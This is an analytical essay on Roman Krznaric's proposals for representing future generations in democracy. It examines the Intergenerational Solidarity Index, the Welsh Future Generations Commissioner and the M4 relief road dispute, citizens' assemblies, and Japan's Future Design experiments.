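# Roman Krznaric's "deep democracy" and institutions for future generations

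## Why Krznaric says democracy leaves out future people

Roman Krznaric, a public philosopher and former political scientist, argues that representative democracy shuts out people not yet born. He made the case in a March 2019 article for BBC Future, which Nairobi Law Monthly reprinted, and at greater length in his book *The Good Ancestor* (2020), which also covers long-term thinking in economics and culture. He calls his remedy "deep democracy", by which he means a democracy redesigned so that its institutions take account of future generations. Other writers use the phrase differently. The Bennett School's *Deep Democracy*, for instance, proposes answering populism with more public deliberation.

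Krznaric proposes deep democracy as a cure for "political presentism", the bias of political systems towards the present and the next election. The legal scholar Karin van Marle (2022), in *Reflections on The Good Ancestor*, lists presentism among the six drivers of short-termism in Krznaric's book, alongside others such as digital distraction and speculative capitalism. The Harvard political theorist Dennis Thompson (2010) had already used the term in *Representing future generations* for a bias in the laws in favour of present over future generations. His version is more careful than Krznaric's in ways discussed below.

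### The argument

In *Does Democracy Need a Time Rebellion?*, Krznaric (2020) starts from the harm people can now do to future generations. He puts the turning point at 16 July 1945, the day of the first nuclear test, when humanity gained the power to destroy its own future. Since then, he argues, people have also created an ecological crisis whose effects will last for decades or centuries, and technological risks from nanotechnology to autonomous weapons.

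Future people have no part in today's decisions that will affect them. They cannot vote, few countries have a public body to represent them, and Krznaric says they have no legal rights, though some courts have disagreed. Politicians also gain little by looking after them. A tax break before an election wins votes, while pension reform or spending on early childhood education brings benefits after the politician has left office. Economists in the 1970s called this the "political business cycle". Companies make it worse by funding campaigns and lobbying for near-term benefits that leave everyone else worse off later. In *The Best Books for Long-Term Thinking*, Krznaric told Caspar Henderson that politicians get no feedback from future generations, so nothing corrects them.

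In *Four Ways to Redesign Democracy for Future Generations* (2020), an essay on the site Resilience, Krznaric argues that the institutions of representative government have to change because short-termism is so deeply built into their structure. He calls the hope that electing better politicians would be enough "wishful thinking".

Most readers will grant the harm, the missing vote and the bad incentives, but Krznaric mostly asserts that better politicians would not solve the problem. Thompson supplies a reason. Democratic rulers hold power for a limited time, and the well-intentioned ones, perhaps more than the others, want to make a difference before it runs out. A parliament full of conscientious people would still lean towards results it could see. But this is also a problem for Krznaric's conclusion, because the politicians who will not pass a long-term policy would have to create a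 long-term institution, fund it and leave it alone afterwards. In *How to be a Good Ancestor*, a largely admiring review for Oxfam, Duncan Green (2020) asks who the "we" who will redesign the system are, how they will take power, and what happens when they disagree about what a good ancestor would do.

Thompson also thinks presentism is partly a virtue. A government that has to answer to living citizens is less likely to sacrifice a whole generation to some utopian or religious goal. Nobody knows in much detail what distant generations will want, but Thompson thinks we should still consider them, because it is safe to assume they will not want toxic chemicals or foul air. Given this uncertainty, he makes a modest proposal, "democratic trusteeship", which asks the present generation mainly to protect later citizens' ability to make collective decisions for themselves. Krznaric wants institutions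 that promote future people's interests across all policy, which requires knowing far more about those interests.

Some of what Krznaric wants can be justified without appealing to the interests of the unborn. Simon Caney, in *Democratic Reform, Intergenerational Justice and the Challenges of the Long-Term*, points out that political myopia also harms the long-term interests of people alive now. Thompson treats that as a separate problem, a failure of prudence, which politicians can address by showing voters that they will benefit later. Politicians can't make that appeal on behalf of people born in 2150, because the voters making the sacrifice would not be the ones who benefit.

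### Colonies, slaves and suffragettes

Krznaric says wealthy countries have "colonised the future" by treating it as a distant outpost with nobody in it, where they are free to dump ecological damage, technological risk, nuclear waste and public debt. Krznaric, who grew up in Australia, takes the metaphor from the country's history. Britain justified its conquest of the continent with the doctrine now known as *terra nullius*, "nobody's land", which treated the Indigenous population as if it did not exist. Krznaric calls the equivalent view of the future *tempus nullius*, meaning empty or unclaimed time.

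Krznaric's comparison with *terra nullius* describes an attitude to the future well, but the analogy is looser than it seems. *Terra nullius* was false when Britain relied on it, because people already lived in Australia. No one lives in the future yet, and the mistake is to act as though no one ever will, or as though future people will have no claim on those who came before them.

Krznaric relies more on a second comparison. He wrote in 2019 that future generations are disenfranchised "in the same way" that slaves and women once were. But women and enslaved people existed, had opinions, and could organise and protest, as many did. A change in the law could let them cast their own votes, even against the people who had claimed to speak for them. Krznaric recognises part of this difference when he notes that the unborn cannot throw themselves in front of the King's horse like a Suffragette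 or block a bridge in Alabama. He takes that as a sign of how little they can do for themselves.

That is fair as a point about need, but the difference also changes the remedy. Democracies usually respond to exclusion by widening participation, and Thompson objects that this cannot help people who "cannot be citizens now". At most, they can have a proxy, a living person chosen by other living people, who estimates what they would want and whom they can never correct or dismiss. Thompson also raises a problem that has no parallel in the history of the suffrage. Today's choices affect who will be born, so it makes little sense to imagine all future people as parties to an agreement about those choices. The comparison holds as a claim that future people's interests count and that governments leave them out, but not as a claim that somebody is withholding a vote they could use.

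Krznaric sometimes blurs the line between the unborn and the young. His 2019 article describes the school strikers inspired by Greta Thunberg as people whom democracy leaves without a voice, directly after a passage about the citizens of tomorrow. But the strikers were already alive, and many are now old enough to vote. By 2020 he was asking why teenage strikers should have to rely on adult proxies when they could have a say themselves. This is a good question, but it applies only to living people. In *Against future generations*, Stephen Humphreys argues that climate debate should drop the generational frame because it obscures boundaries that matter.

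### Four design principles, and the case for cities

By Krznaric's count, activists, policymakers and academics have proposed more than 70 ways to build long-term thinking into democratic institutions. He groups the most promising under four design principles, which he does not offer as a blueprint:

- Guardians of the future: public officials or bodies charged with representing future generations, such as the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales.
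- Citizens' assemblies: groups of residents, chosen by lot, who deliberate on public questions. In Japan's Future Design movement some of them speak as residents of 2060.
- Intergenerational rights: legal protection for future people, which the American organisation Our Children's Trust has sought in the courts.
- Devolution: moving power away from central government, above all to cities.

Unlike the other proposals, devolution gives future people neither a representative nor a right. Krznaric favours it because he thinks corporations and other vested interests typically capture central government, and that cities have a better record on long-term problems such as ecological damage, migration and housing. He cites the 279 US mayors, representing one in five Americans, who pledged in 2017 to uphold the Paris climate agreement after President Trump withdrew from it. He also cites Amsterdam,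 which adopted the "doughnut" model of the economist Kate Raworth (his partner), and C40, a network of more than 90 cities committed to climate action. These are mostly pledges and plans, and he gives no figures for what the cities achieved. Local government can also be short-sighted, since mayors face elections too, developers and homeowners lobby city halls, and a city can push its problems onto the next town.

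His national evidence is weaker still. He writes that decentralised countries "such as Switzerland and Japan" do better on the *Intergenerational Solidarity Index*, a country ranking explained below. In its country table, Switzerland is 4th, but Japan is 29th, one place behind Germany. Three other federations rank lower than Japan, with Australia 50th, Canada 55th and the United States 62nd, while France, which is not very decentralised, is 7th. Decentralised states might still score higher on average, but his two examples do not establish that.

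### The enlightened despot

Someone who accepts this diagnosis could conclude instead that democracy is the wrong tool. In *If I ruled the world*, a column for Prospect magazine, the astronomer Martin Rees (2014) wrote that "only an enlightened despot" could push through the measures needed this century. Given the title, he might have been joking. When Krznaric asked him about it at a public event, Rees said he had been "semi-serious" and cited China's investment in solar power as an example of what authoritarian planning can do.

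Krznaric first answers that dictators seldom stay benign. He then argues, in the openDemocracy essay *To solve the climate crisis, we need more democracy, not less*, that admirers of China and Singapore pick the best cases and forget Saudi Arabia, Russia and Cambodia. He has also pointed out that Sweden, without authoritarian rule, gets almost 60% of its electricity from renewables, against 26% in China. That comparison is weak evidence, because a country with few people and many rivers can reach a high share without unusual foresight. He needed a comparison across many countries, and he found one in the Intergenerational Solidarity Index.

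### How the index works

Jamie McQuilkin, an interdisciplinary scientist, began the index as a thesis at the University of Iceland, published it in a journal in 2018 and revised it for *The Good Ancestor*. It is meant to capture investments or sacrifices "intended to increase or sustain the wellbeing of future generations". According to the method page, *About the Index*, it uses ten indicators, each converted to a scale from 1 to 100. Nine of them fall into three groups:

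- Environmental: change in forest cover, economic output relative to carbon footprint, and the share of energy from renewable and nuclear sources.
- Economic: inequality of wealth, the current account balance (roughly, whether a country pays its way with the rest of the world), and net savings adjusted for things like resource depletion.
- Social: pupils per teacher in primary schools, child mortality compared with what a country's income would predict, and the birth rate.

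The tenth indicator, production of fossil fuels per head, works as a penalty. McQuilkin takes the ordinary (arithmetic) mean within each group, then the geometric mean of the three results, and then applies the penalty. If $E$, $W$ and $S$ are the environmental, economic and social scores and $P$ is the score on fossil fuels, with 100 for a country that produces none, then

$$\text{index} = \sqrt[3]{E \times W \times S} \times \left(\frac{P}{100}\right)^{0.1}$$

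If a country scores 40, 60 and 90 on the three groups, its geometric mean is 60 (the cube root of their product, 216,000), a little below the ordinary average of 63. The geometric mean is meant to pull the total towards the weakest group, because good schools do little to make up for a wrecked environment. If the country also scores 50 on fossil fuels, the multiplier is $0.5^{0.1}$, or about 0.93, and the final score is about 56.

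According to the method page, the worst possible penalty score, 1 out of 100, cuts a country's score by 33%, but the page's own formula gives about 37%. Norway's score shows a bigger discrepancy. The table puts its fossil fuel production at 1,650 gigajoules per head, and the penalty score reaches its minimum at 1,000. Under the formula, Norway could therefore score no more than 63, yet the table gives it 67.8. Something in the published scale, formula or data must be wrong. It would take much larger errors to overturn the broad pattern, but individual ranks deserve some caution.

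### What the index shows about democracies

Krznaric and McQuilkin compared the scores of 122 countries with their ratings on the Liberal Democracy Index of V-Dem, a research centre at the University of Gothenburg. For this index, experts judge such things as free elections, civil liberties and checks on the executive. Krznaric and McQuilkin split both scales at the midpoint, classing each country as a democracy or an autocracy, and as long-term or short-term.

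| | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Number of countries | 60 | 62 |
| Average score | 60 | 42 |
| Share counted as long-term | 75% | 37% |
| Among the top 25 | 21 | 4 |
| Among the bottom 25 | 4 | 21 |

Iceland came first, with Sweden and Nepal behind it. China was 25th, Singapore 41st and the United Kingdom 45th.

This is a pretty good reply to Rees. If despotism reliably produced long-term policy, some sign of it should appear among 62 autocracies, but on average they do worse than democracies. Krznaric's more modest claim that there is no systematic evidence that autocracies do better fits the data well.

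This correlation does not show that democracy makes governments more far-sighted, because wealth may explain part of it. Many of the lowest-scoring countries are poor, and poor countries have trouble paying for teachers whatever their system of government. McQuilkin adjusts child mortality for income but does not adjust the pupil-teacher ratio. Income per head accounted for only 22% of the variation in scores in the 2018 edition, and Nepal's third place shows that a poor country can do well. Still, Krznaric does not control for income when he compares the averages of 60 and 42, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap is due to democracy.

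The threshold for "long-term" is also low. A country needs only to score above 50.5, the midpoint of the scale. The United States scores 52.5, and Russia, one of Krznaric's standard examples of a short-sighted autocracy, scores 52.7.

A country gets full marks on the birth rate indicator at 1.8 children per woman, though the method page describes this figure as open to much debate. It also gets full marks for any current account balance at or above zero. One country's surplus is another's deficit, and the method page includes the caveat that this scoring may reward looking after one's own descendants at the expense of other people's. The ten indicators leave out nuclear waste and dangerous technologies, which are prominent in Krznaric's account of the harm, and public debt, which he lists among the things dumped on the future. McQuilkin considered central government debt but rejected it,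 partly because he does not regard it as a sign of short-termism.

The findings also fit poorly with Krznaric's diagnosis that the electoral cycle is an "inherent design flaw" of democratic systems. If elections were the main cause of short-termism, countries without competitive elections should do better on this index, but they do worse. FDSD's *The Intergenerational Solidarity Index* (2022), a summary by a foundation concerned with democracy and sustainability, reasonably concludes that short-termism is not inherent in democracy. Krznaric's diagnosis can be reconciled with the findings if autocrats also have short horizons, or if elections do some harm while courts and a free press do more good. Either explanation would be compatible with reform, but both suggest that the electoral cycle accounts for less short-termism than Krznaric claims.

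Other indices do not fill the gap. *Intergenerational Justice in Aging Societies* (2013) covers 29 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, so it cannot compare democracy with autocracy. *An index of intergenerational justice* (Galasso, Galeotti and colleagues, 2025) covers European countries and compares age groups among people alive today. The data page for McQuilkin's *Intergenerational Solidarity Index* still offers the 2019 edition, with a note that the index is "under active development".

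Even a flawless version of the comparison would provide little evidence about deep democracy, because it compares ordinary democracies with autocracies. Green complains that the book identifies democracies that score well, but that Krznaric then turns to his own proposals without looking into how those democracies got there. A useful test of the proposals would compare democracies that have guardians, assemblies or enforceable rights with similar democracies that lack them. In one rough check of this kind, in the 2018 edition, countries whose constitutions mention future generations scored no better, on average, than the rest.

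## Guardians of the future and the Welsh commissioner

Krznaric's first design principle, the guardian of the future, covers bodies with very different powers. The weakest can only advise. Others can investigate a public body and publish what they find, delay a bill while they prepare an opinion on it, or go to court. A guardian could in principle have a veto, though none of these four examples does.

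| Guardian | Strongest power | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Finland's Committee for the Future (from 1993) | Advises parliament on long-term questions | Still in place |
| Future Generations Commissioner for Wales (from 2016) | Reviews a public body and makes recommendations | Still in place, with its second holder |
| Israel's Commissioner for Future Generations (2001 to 2006) | Could delay legislation | Ended after a single term |
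| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations (from 2008) | Could take environmental cases to court | Lost its independence in a 2012 merger |

Finland's committee differs from the others because its members are MPs. This avoids the objection that they are unelected, but they face the same elections that Krznaric blames for short-termism. Derek Walker, the current Commissioner in Wales, wants the Senedd (the Welsh Parliament) to set up a similar committee, as his office explains in *Future generations don't have a vote*.

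Krznaric writes that Israel abolished its commissioner because the post had too much power to delay legislation. Two academics, Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor MacKillop, gave much the same account in evidence for *Fit for the Future?* (2026), the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's review of the Welsh Act after ten years. The guardian's powers may not have been the reason for Hungary's merger, which came with a new constitution that combined several specialist ombudsmen into one office.

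### What the Welsh Act requires

The Welsh Act came into force in April 2016 and now applies to 55 public bodies, including the Welsh Government, local councils and health boards. It sets seven well-being goals: a Wales that is more prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible, with cohesive communities, and with a vibrant culture and thriving Welsh language.

Each public body has to set its own "well-being objectives", designed to contribute as much as possible to these goals, and take all reasonable steps to meet them. In doing so it must follow the "sustainable development principle", which means meeting the needs of the present without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. The Act breaks the principle down into five ways of working:

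- Long-term: balance short-term needs against the need to safeguard long-term ones.
- Prevention: act early to stop problems occurring or getting worse.
- Integration: consider how an objective affects the seven goals and the objectives of other bodies.
- Collaboration: work with anyone who could help meet the objectives.
- Involvement: include people with an interest in the goals, who should reflect the diversity of the area.

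Most of the Act's duties concern how a public body reaches its decisions, so a council that has properly considered the long term can still choose the short-term option. Caer Smyth, of Cardiff University, told the Senedd committee that judges could probably enforce some of the duties, but that these were procedural. Several environmental groups and a national park authority told the committee that nobody had yet used the Act successfully to challenge a public body's decision.

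Two officials check on the public bodies. The Auditor General for Wales examines whether the bodies follow the sustainable development principle when they set objectives and take steps to meet them. Adrian Crompton, who was Auditor General during the inquiry, wanted a broader remit to examine how bodies carry out the Act as a whole. The Commissioner mostly advises and encourages, and the Commissioner's strongest tool is the section 20 review.

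Under section 20 of the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*, the Commissioner may review how far a body is "safeguarding the ability of future generations to meet their needs". The body must take part and provide evidence. If the Commissioner makes recommendations, section 22 requires the body to publish a response and take all reasonable steps to follow them, unless it has good reason not to or decides on an alternative. This amounts to "comply or explain", with broad exceptions. Walker told the committee that bodies must respond to his recommendations but need not carry them out.

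Krznaric describes the Commissioner as an official who looks thirty years ahead and can only "name and shame". The thirty-year figure is his own, since the long-term way of working sets no number of years. "Name and shame" is mostly accurate, but it leaves out the duty to cooperate and to give reasons, as well as the influence of a power held in reserve. Sophie Howe, the first Commissioner, told the committee that the threat of a section 20 review had sometimes been enough to get a body to act.

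### The M4 relief road

One of Howe's best-known fights was over the "Black Route", a 14-mile motorway the Welsh Government wanted to build south of Newport to take traffic off the M4 at the Brynglas tunnels. The government estimated the cost at £1.1 billion. The BBC's *M4 relief road* reported that in 2017, a week before a public inquiry opened, Howe called the plan "ill-conceived" and said it should not go ahead.

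Howe and the government then disagreed over what the Act meant. The government's barrister told the inquiry that ministers would have to trade off economic, social, environmental and cultural aims against one another. Howe said this was wrong and could set a "dangerous precedent", according to the BBC's *M4 plan could set dangerous precedent, says commissioner*. In its closing submission, the government called her suggestion that the road conflicted with the Act "wholly unwarranted", as Clark (2018) reported in *Future Generations chief under fire for M4 relief road criticism*.

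On 4 June 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the road, although the inspector who ran the inquiry had recommended building it. Howe (2019) welcomed the decision as "brave", but her legal disagreement with the government continued. Later that month, Clark (2019) reported in *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act* that Howe had arranged a meeting with the government about their "fundamental differences" over how to interpret the Act.

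The Act's contribution is hard to judge. Drakeford cancelled the road on cost and environmental grounds (Black 2026, *A U-turn too far*), which a First Minister could have done without the Act. The government's own lawyers had argued at the inquiry that the Act allowed the road. Howe probably made it easier to refuse, by giving official backing to objections that environmental groups and some Labour politicians were already making. But she and other witnesses told the Senedd committee that it is difficult to attribute any particular decision to the Act.

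The government set up a commission to find alternatives and, in its *Written statement M4 Newport next steps*, used the Act's language in telling it to consider "the needs of current and future generations". The commission recommended public transport, including new rail stations. In June 2021 the government paused all new road building, which Howe (2021) took as a response to her *Future Generations Report 2020*.

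The rejection of the Black Route has held so far, but the question of a new road has returned. Plaid Cymru took over the Welsh Government after the May 2026 election. During the campaign its leader, Rhun ap Iorwerth, had supported a new road to relieve the tunnels, according to Swansea Bay News' *Plaid rules out Newport M4 relief road as minister promises 'balanced package'*. On the morning of 6 October 2026, before an announcement on the M4, Walker urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards" and warned about that summer's extreme heat and wildfires, Price (2026) reported in *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*.

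Ministers ruled out the Black Route that day but began an 18-month study of "roads-based" options, which could include a different new motorway or larger tunnels. They also promised shorter-term spending on stations and buses. The transport blogger Ames (2026), in *In search of the least best solution*, points out that the review behind the announcement excluded tolls and road charging from the start, on the grounds that the government was not pursuing them. Labour's Welsh leader, Ken Skates, then went further than Plaid by calling for an amended version of the road his own party had cancelled (Ames, 2026, *Newport M4 congestion*).

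Two Commissioners have now opposed a relief road under two governments. The Act gave an official the job of making the long-term case in public each time, which has some value. Ministers could still decide how much weight to give that case.

### Project Ynni and the data centres

Howe carried out two section 20 reviews. The first looked at how nine public bodies spend £6.3 billion a year on buildings, goods and services, according to Wales247. The second, described in the Commissioner's *Section 20 review 2022*, examined the Welsh Government and drew on more than 40 evidence sessions. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, told the Senedd committee that it was unclear whether section 20 reviews had led to any change.

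Walker began the third review in 2026 and calls it Project Ynni, from the Welsh word for energy. When the project launched in July, Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (2026) reported that it would examine how "Welsh ministers and public bodies" plan and deliver energy policy. By the time the formal review began, its scope had narrowed to six councils and the four corporate joint committees, which are regional partnerships for economic development.

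The Commissioner's office gives its reasons in *Welcome to the review of energy policy and decision-making in Wales*. Wales is behind schedule on its aim of getting all its electricity from renewables by 2035, and many people feel that the transition is not bringing their communities the long-term benefits it should. The review will look at how the ten bodies use their land, planning duties, investments and purchasing power. Examining all 55 would have taken more time and money than the office has. Joe Rossiter of the Institute of Welsh Affairs is doing most of the research, and the findings are due between April and June 2027. The focus makes sense because local bodies control a lot of land and planning decisions, but ministers, who set national energy policy, are no longer under formal review.

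In November 2026 Walker called for a pause on approving new AI data centres across Wales until national guidance and safeguards existed, as Price (2026) reported in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*. The industry is growing quickly. Senedd Research's *Data centres in Wales* (2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 Wales had 154 megawatts of capacity, more than any other part of Great Britain outside London, and the country now has two AI Growth Zones. Shipton (2026), in *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*, describes the aim as a pause until somebody can assess the centres' collective environmental impact. The concern is sensible because councils decide planning applications one at a time and can easily miss the projects' combined impact.

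However, the call is only advice, and Walker cannot suspend an application or order ministers to do so. Ministers can step in, and earlier that month they "called in" a huge data centre planned for Cardiff, less than 24 hours before the council's planning committee was due to meet. Shipton (2026) reported the decision in *Huge data centre planned for Cardiff 'called in' by Welsh Government* nine days before news of Walker's call, so the decision was not a response to him, and it concerned only one site. In early December the countryside charity CPRW also backed a general pause.

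### Ten years of the Act

In 2025 the Auditor General found that the Act was "changing conversations" and influencing longer-term planning and everyday decisions. He also found that some public bodies had given it little or no explicit thought, and concluded that it was not driving the system-wide change it was intended to bring. He singled out the health system as having "some way to go". Walker told the BBC that he was frustrated with progress (*Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*).

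The Senedd committee came to similar conclusions in March 2026, finding that implementation had been slow and mixed. Few of the nearly 350 people it consulted knew much about the Act, though participants liked its aims once someone explained them, and many thought that public consultations were tokenistic. The Institute of Welsh Affairs warned of "future-generations washing", in which bodies use the Act's vocabulary while carrying on as before. Jenny Rathbone, the committee's chair, said in the Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026) that public bodies were "still reaching for short-term fixes".

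The dispute over preventive spending shows how little power the Commissioner has to insist on anything. Walker recommended that the government ring-fence a budget for prevention and increase it over time. The Auditor General suggested further ways to encourage such spending. The previous, Labour-led government rejected both recommendations because it did not want to restrict local bodies and thought it hard to separate preventive spending from the rest. Those are reasonable arguments, but prevention is one of the Act's five ways of working, and both officials who monitor the Act had asked for more of it.

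The Commissioner's office also has a very small budget. The economist Calvin Jones told the committee that it gets £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector of almost £30 billion, or roughly £1 for every £19,000. Section 20 reviews cost extra, and a change in accounting rules means that the office can no longer save up reserves to pay for them. The committee considered the reviews an effective way of holding public bodies to account and called the funding problem "unacceptable". It also said it was awkward for ministers to set the budget of someone whose job includes criticising them.

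The committee wants the next government to consider letting the Commissioner start legal challenges to decisions that go against the Act's principles and goals. It also wants the government to consider having the Senedd appoint and fund the Commissioner, with the law changed by early 2029, in time for the next Commissioner.

Jane Hutt, the minister responsible for the Act before the election, told the committee that she saw no need for further change on enforcement, and that denying people legally enforceable rights under the Act was an "intentional policy choice". The decision on enforcement is now up to the Plaid Cymru government. Sioned Williams, a Plaid member, sat on the committee. The committee asked for the draft results of a wider review of the Act by June 2027.

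### How strong should a guardian be?

Krznaric wants a stronger guardian than the Welsh one. He backed Today for Tomorrow, a campaign for a UK-wide commissioner with legal powers. John Bird, founder of the *Big Issue* magazine and a member of the House of Lords, introduced a private member's bill with the same aim, but it lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in 2022.

Governments can ignore a weak guardian, as has happened in Wales, but a strong one is an unelected check on elected politicians, who may abolish it. Jane Davidson, the former minister who first championed the Act, opposed adding penalties, and some public bodies warned that stricter enforcement would replace cooperation with box-ticking.

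The evidence that an office's strength leads to its abolition is thin, since it comes only from Israel and perhaps Hungary. Weakness also offers little protection, because a government that finds the Welsh Commissioner annoying can cut the office's funding without repealing anything. Having the Senedd appoint and fund the office would help prevent this and give the Commissioner a mandate from more than one party.

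The objection about legitimacy is more serious. Ministers choose the Commissioner, and Howe told the M4 inquiry in her *Proof of evidence* that she had previously been a special adviser to two First Ministers. Future generations had no say in her appointment and could not correct her. This matters most when people disagree about what future generations need, as they can over motorways and data centres. A Commissioner can argue that people in 2080 would rather inherit an unspoiled wetland than a motorway, and a minister can reply that they would rather inherit a richer economy, but neither can check what those people would prefer.

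Democracies accept unelected auditors and judges, but they mostly apply standards that others have written. The kind of power a guardian has therefore matters as well as the amount. A guardian who can delay or veto a bill sets their own judgement against the legislature's. One who goes to court asks a judge whether a public body has obeyed a law that elected members passed, and those members can change the law if they dislike the ruling.

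The committee's proposal still has a problem, because a goal like "a more prosperous Wales" is so broad that a judge could hardly decide whether a motorway breaches it without making transport policy. Howe suggested a narrower power, letting the Commissioner go to court when a body fails to comply with the requirements of a section 20 review. This seems better because it would give the reviews some force while leaving most policy choices with people voters can remove.

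Krznaric worries that young people have to rely on adult proxies. Wales partly addresses this by letting sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds vote in Senedd elections and by giving children their own commissioner, a type of post that Walker's deputy ranks as stronger than Walker's. Teenagers will live with the results of today's decisions for longer than most voters, which is a good reason to listen to them about 2070. But they know no more than their grandparents about what people will want in 2150, and they have present interests, such as cheaper housing.

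The Senedd committee confused young people with the unborn when it thanked the children in its focus groups for "representing the views and frustrations of future generations". Anyone who speaks for the unborn is a proxy, whatever their age, but reformers can change how many people share the job and how they are chosen. Krznaric's second proposal gives the job to ordinary residents drawn by lot.

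## Citizens' assemblies and Japan's Future Design

To form a citizens' assembly, organisers invite a large number of people at random. They draw lots among those who accept, adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and region. Political scientists call this sortition. Over several weekends, the members hear evidence from experts and campaigners, discuss it in small groups with a facilitator, and vote on recommendations.

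In his Resilience essay, Krznaric gives two reasons to expect longer views from such a body. Its members have time for the "slow thinking" that long-range problems need, and selection by lot brings in people from many parts of society, which makes it harder for the usual elites to dominate. Members also don't face re-election, so they lack the electoral incentive behind political presentism.

Krznaric supports this with research by the political scientist Graham Smith, who wrote that assemblies "outperform traditional democratic institutions in orienting participants to consider long-term implications". Smith's claim is about what participants consider, so it could be true even if governments ignored every recommendation. Krznaric went further when he told Henderson that "all the evidence" shows that randomly selected assemblies are much better than politicians at focusing on long-term policy.

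His examples don't establish that. Climate Assembly UK, for instance, discussed how to reach net zero emissions by 2050, a target Parliament had already put into law, so politicians had chosen the long horizon. A fair test would give an assembly and a group of legislators the same question and evidence, and Krznaric's essays describe no such comparison.

Organisers also choose who gives evidence. In September 2022, Krznaric presented slides titled "How to Be a Good Ancestor" to Ireland's Citizens' Assembly on Biodiversity Loss. Members who hear a talk like that will probably think more about their descendants, whatever effect random selection has.

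### Advising, delaying or governing

Ireland's assemblies only advise. Parliament sets the question, and elected politicians, or voters in a referendum, make the decision.

The Canadian environmental campaigner David Suzuki wants to go much further. In the article that Nairobi Law Monthly reprinted, Krznaric describes Suzuki's plan to replace Canada's elected politicians with randomly selected citizens, who would have no party affiliation and would each serve six years. This would end the electoral cycle, but voters would also lose the power to remove lawmakers they disliked. The argument about elites is weaker here too, because lobbyists would have six years to get to know the members, rather than a few weekends.

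Krznaric himself proposes turning the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, into a "House of the Future" that considers how today's decisions affect later generations. He doesn't spell out how it would choose its members or what powers it would have. If it kept the Lords' present powers, it could revise bills and delay most of them for about a year, but the elected House of Commons could eventually overrule it. He suggests it could use a method from Japan.

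### How Future Design works

The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo founded Future Design, whose participants speak as residents of a future year. His theory starts with parents who eat less during a food shortage so that their children can have more. Saijo (2025), in *Future design*, argues that people can extend this concern to strangers in later generations. He calls this ability "futurability", meaning that people feel happy when they aim for the happiness of future generations, even if they give up immediate gains. In his view, markets, democracy and science fail to bring it out. Saijo wants procedures that change people's preferences, whereas economists who design institutions usually take preferences as fixed and look for rules that steer self-interest towards a good result.

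According to Krznaric, the Future Design movement was directly inspired by the seventh-generation principle of many Native American communities, under which decision-makers should consider people living about 150 years ahead. In his slides for the Irish assembly, he quoted Chief Oren Lyons of the Onondaga Nation, who described chiefs in council asking, "Will this be to the benefit of the seventh generation?"

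Future Design has a much shorter time horizon. Its best-known target year, 2060, came from Japan's Cabinet Office, which had asked local governments to describe their vision for that year. The small town of Yahaba began its sessions in 2015, and someone who was 30 then will be 75 in 2060. Many of the future residents the participants imagined were therefore already alive, and some were participants themselves.

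A full session now usually has four steps:

1. Participants discuss the issue as current residents.
2. They look back at decisions made before their time and consider which deserve gratitude and which deserve criticism.
3. They imagine travelling to the future year without ageing, and describe life there as residents. In Yahaba they put on *happi*, coats that people wear at the town's festivals, which Krznaric describes as ceremonial yellow robes.
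4. They write a "future history" of how the town got there and advise the present on what to do.

In early sessions, one group spoke for the present and another, the imaginary future generation, spoke for 2060, and the two then tried to agree. Saijo says that these discussions often ended in deadlock, so everyone now takes the present view first, then the future view, and has to reconcile the two themselves. The change probably improved the meetings, but it made the results harder to interpret. Researchers can no longer compare people who have imagined 2060 with people who haven't, and opinions may shift simply because the discussion has gone on for longer.

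Krznaric treats Future Design as a kind of citizens' assembly, but Saijo does not insist on choosing participants by lot (sortition), partly because people who don't yet exist can't be included in the draw. This reason is weak, since organisers could still draw lots among the living people who will play the role of future people. Saijo would also like G7 leaders to try the method, which would do little to limit the influence of elites.

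The two men also disagree about ordinary assemblies. Saijo groups them with parliaments and city councils as "present design", in which people struggle to get beyond their current circumstances. If he is right, slow thinking and a mixed membership won't be enough to get members to think further ahead.

### The sustainability game

Saijo and three colleagues first tested the method in 2014, in an experiment they published in 2017. They put 180 students at Kochi University of Technology into groups of three. Each group represented one generation in a sequence of five, and had ten minutes to choose one of two sums of money and agree on how to divide it.

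The first group could take 3,600 yen (option A) or 2,700 yen (option B). Choosing A reduced both sums by 900 yen for the next group, while choosing B, the sustainable option, left them unchanged.

If the first group divides its money equally, option A gives each member 1,200 yen and option B gives 900, so choosing the sustainable option, B, costs each member 300 yen. But if the group chooses A, the second group has to choose between 2,700 and 1,800 yen, and every later group is 900 yen worse off as well. Five groups in a row that choose A will earn 3,600, 2,700, 1,800, 900 and 0 yen, a total of 9,000, while five that choose B will earn a total of 13,500.

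In seven of the twelve sequences, one member of each group had to negotiate on behalf of the groups that followed. This person earned nothing extra for doing so and still took a share of the current group's money.

| | No one speaking for later groups | One member speaking for later groups |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 25 | 35 |
| Chose the sustainable option | 7 (28%) | 21 (60%) |

The other two members also changed their minds. About 54% of them ended up favouring the sustainable option, compared with 28% of students in groups where no one spoke for the future. Some must have found the arguments persuasive, or at least hard to refuse.

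The 60 groups provide weaker evidence than 60 independent groups would, because each could see what earlier groups in its sequence had chosen. The researchers also warned that Japanese students taking instructions from professors may have felt pressure to play the role they were given. The 28% figure is awkward for Krznaric because those groups also deliberated, yet most took the larger sum. But a ten-minute discussion among three students is a poor substitute for several weekends with experts.

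Saijo (2024), in *Futurability, Survivability, and the Non‐Steady State in the Intergenerational Sustainability Dilemma*, turned the game into a simple model of survival. If generation $i$ has resources $y_i$ and invests $f_i$ of them, the next generation has

$$y_{i+1} = y_i + (f_i - 9)$$

Each generation needs at least 15 units to survive. If the first has 36 and consumes them all, the second has 27. It can still repair the damage by living on 15 and investing 12, which leaves the third with 30. If the third also lives on 15 and invests the rest, the fourth is back to 36. By then, two generations have lived on the bare minimum to make up for the first one's consumption. Saijo admires their sacrifice, but it is close to what Thompson feared when he praised democracies for being reluctant to sacrifice a generation.

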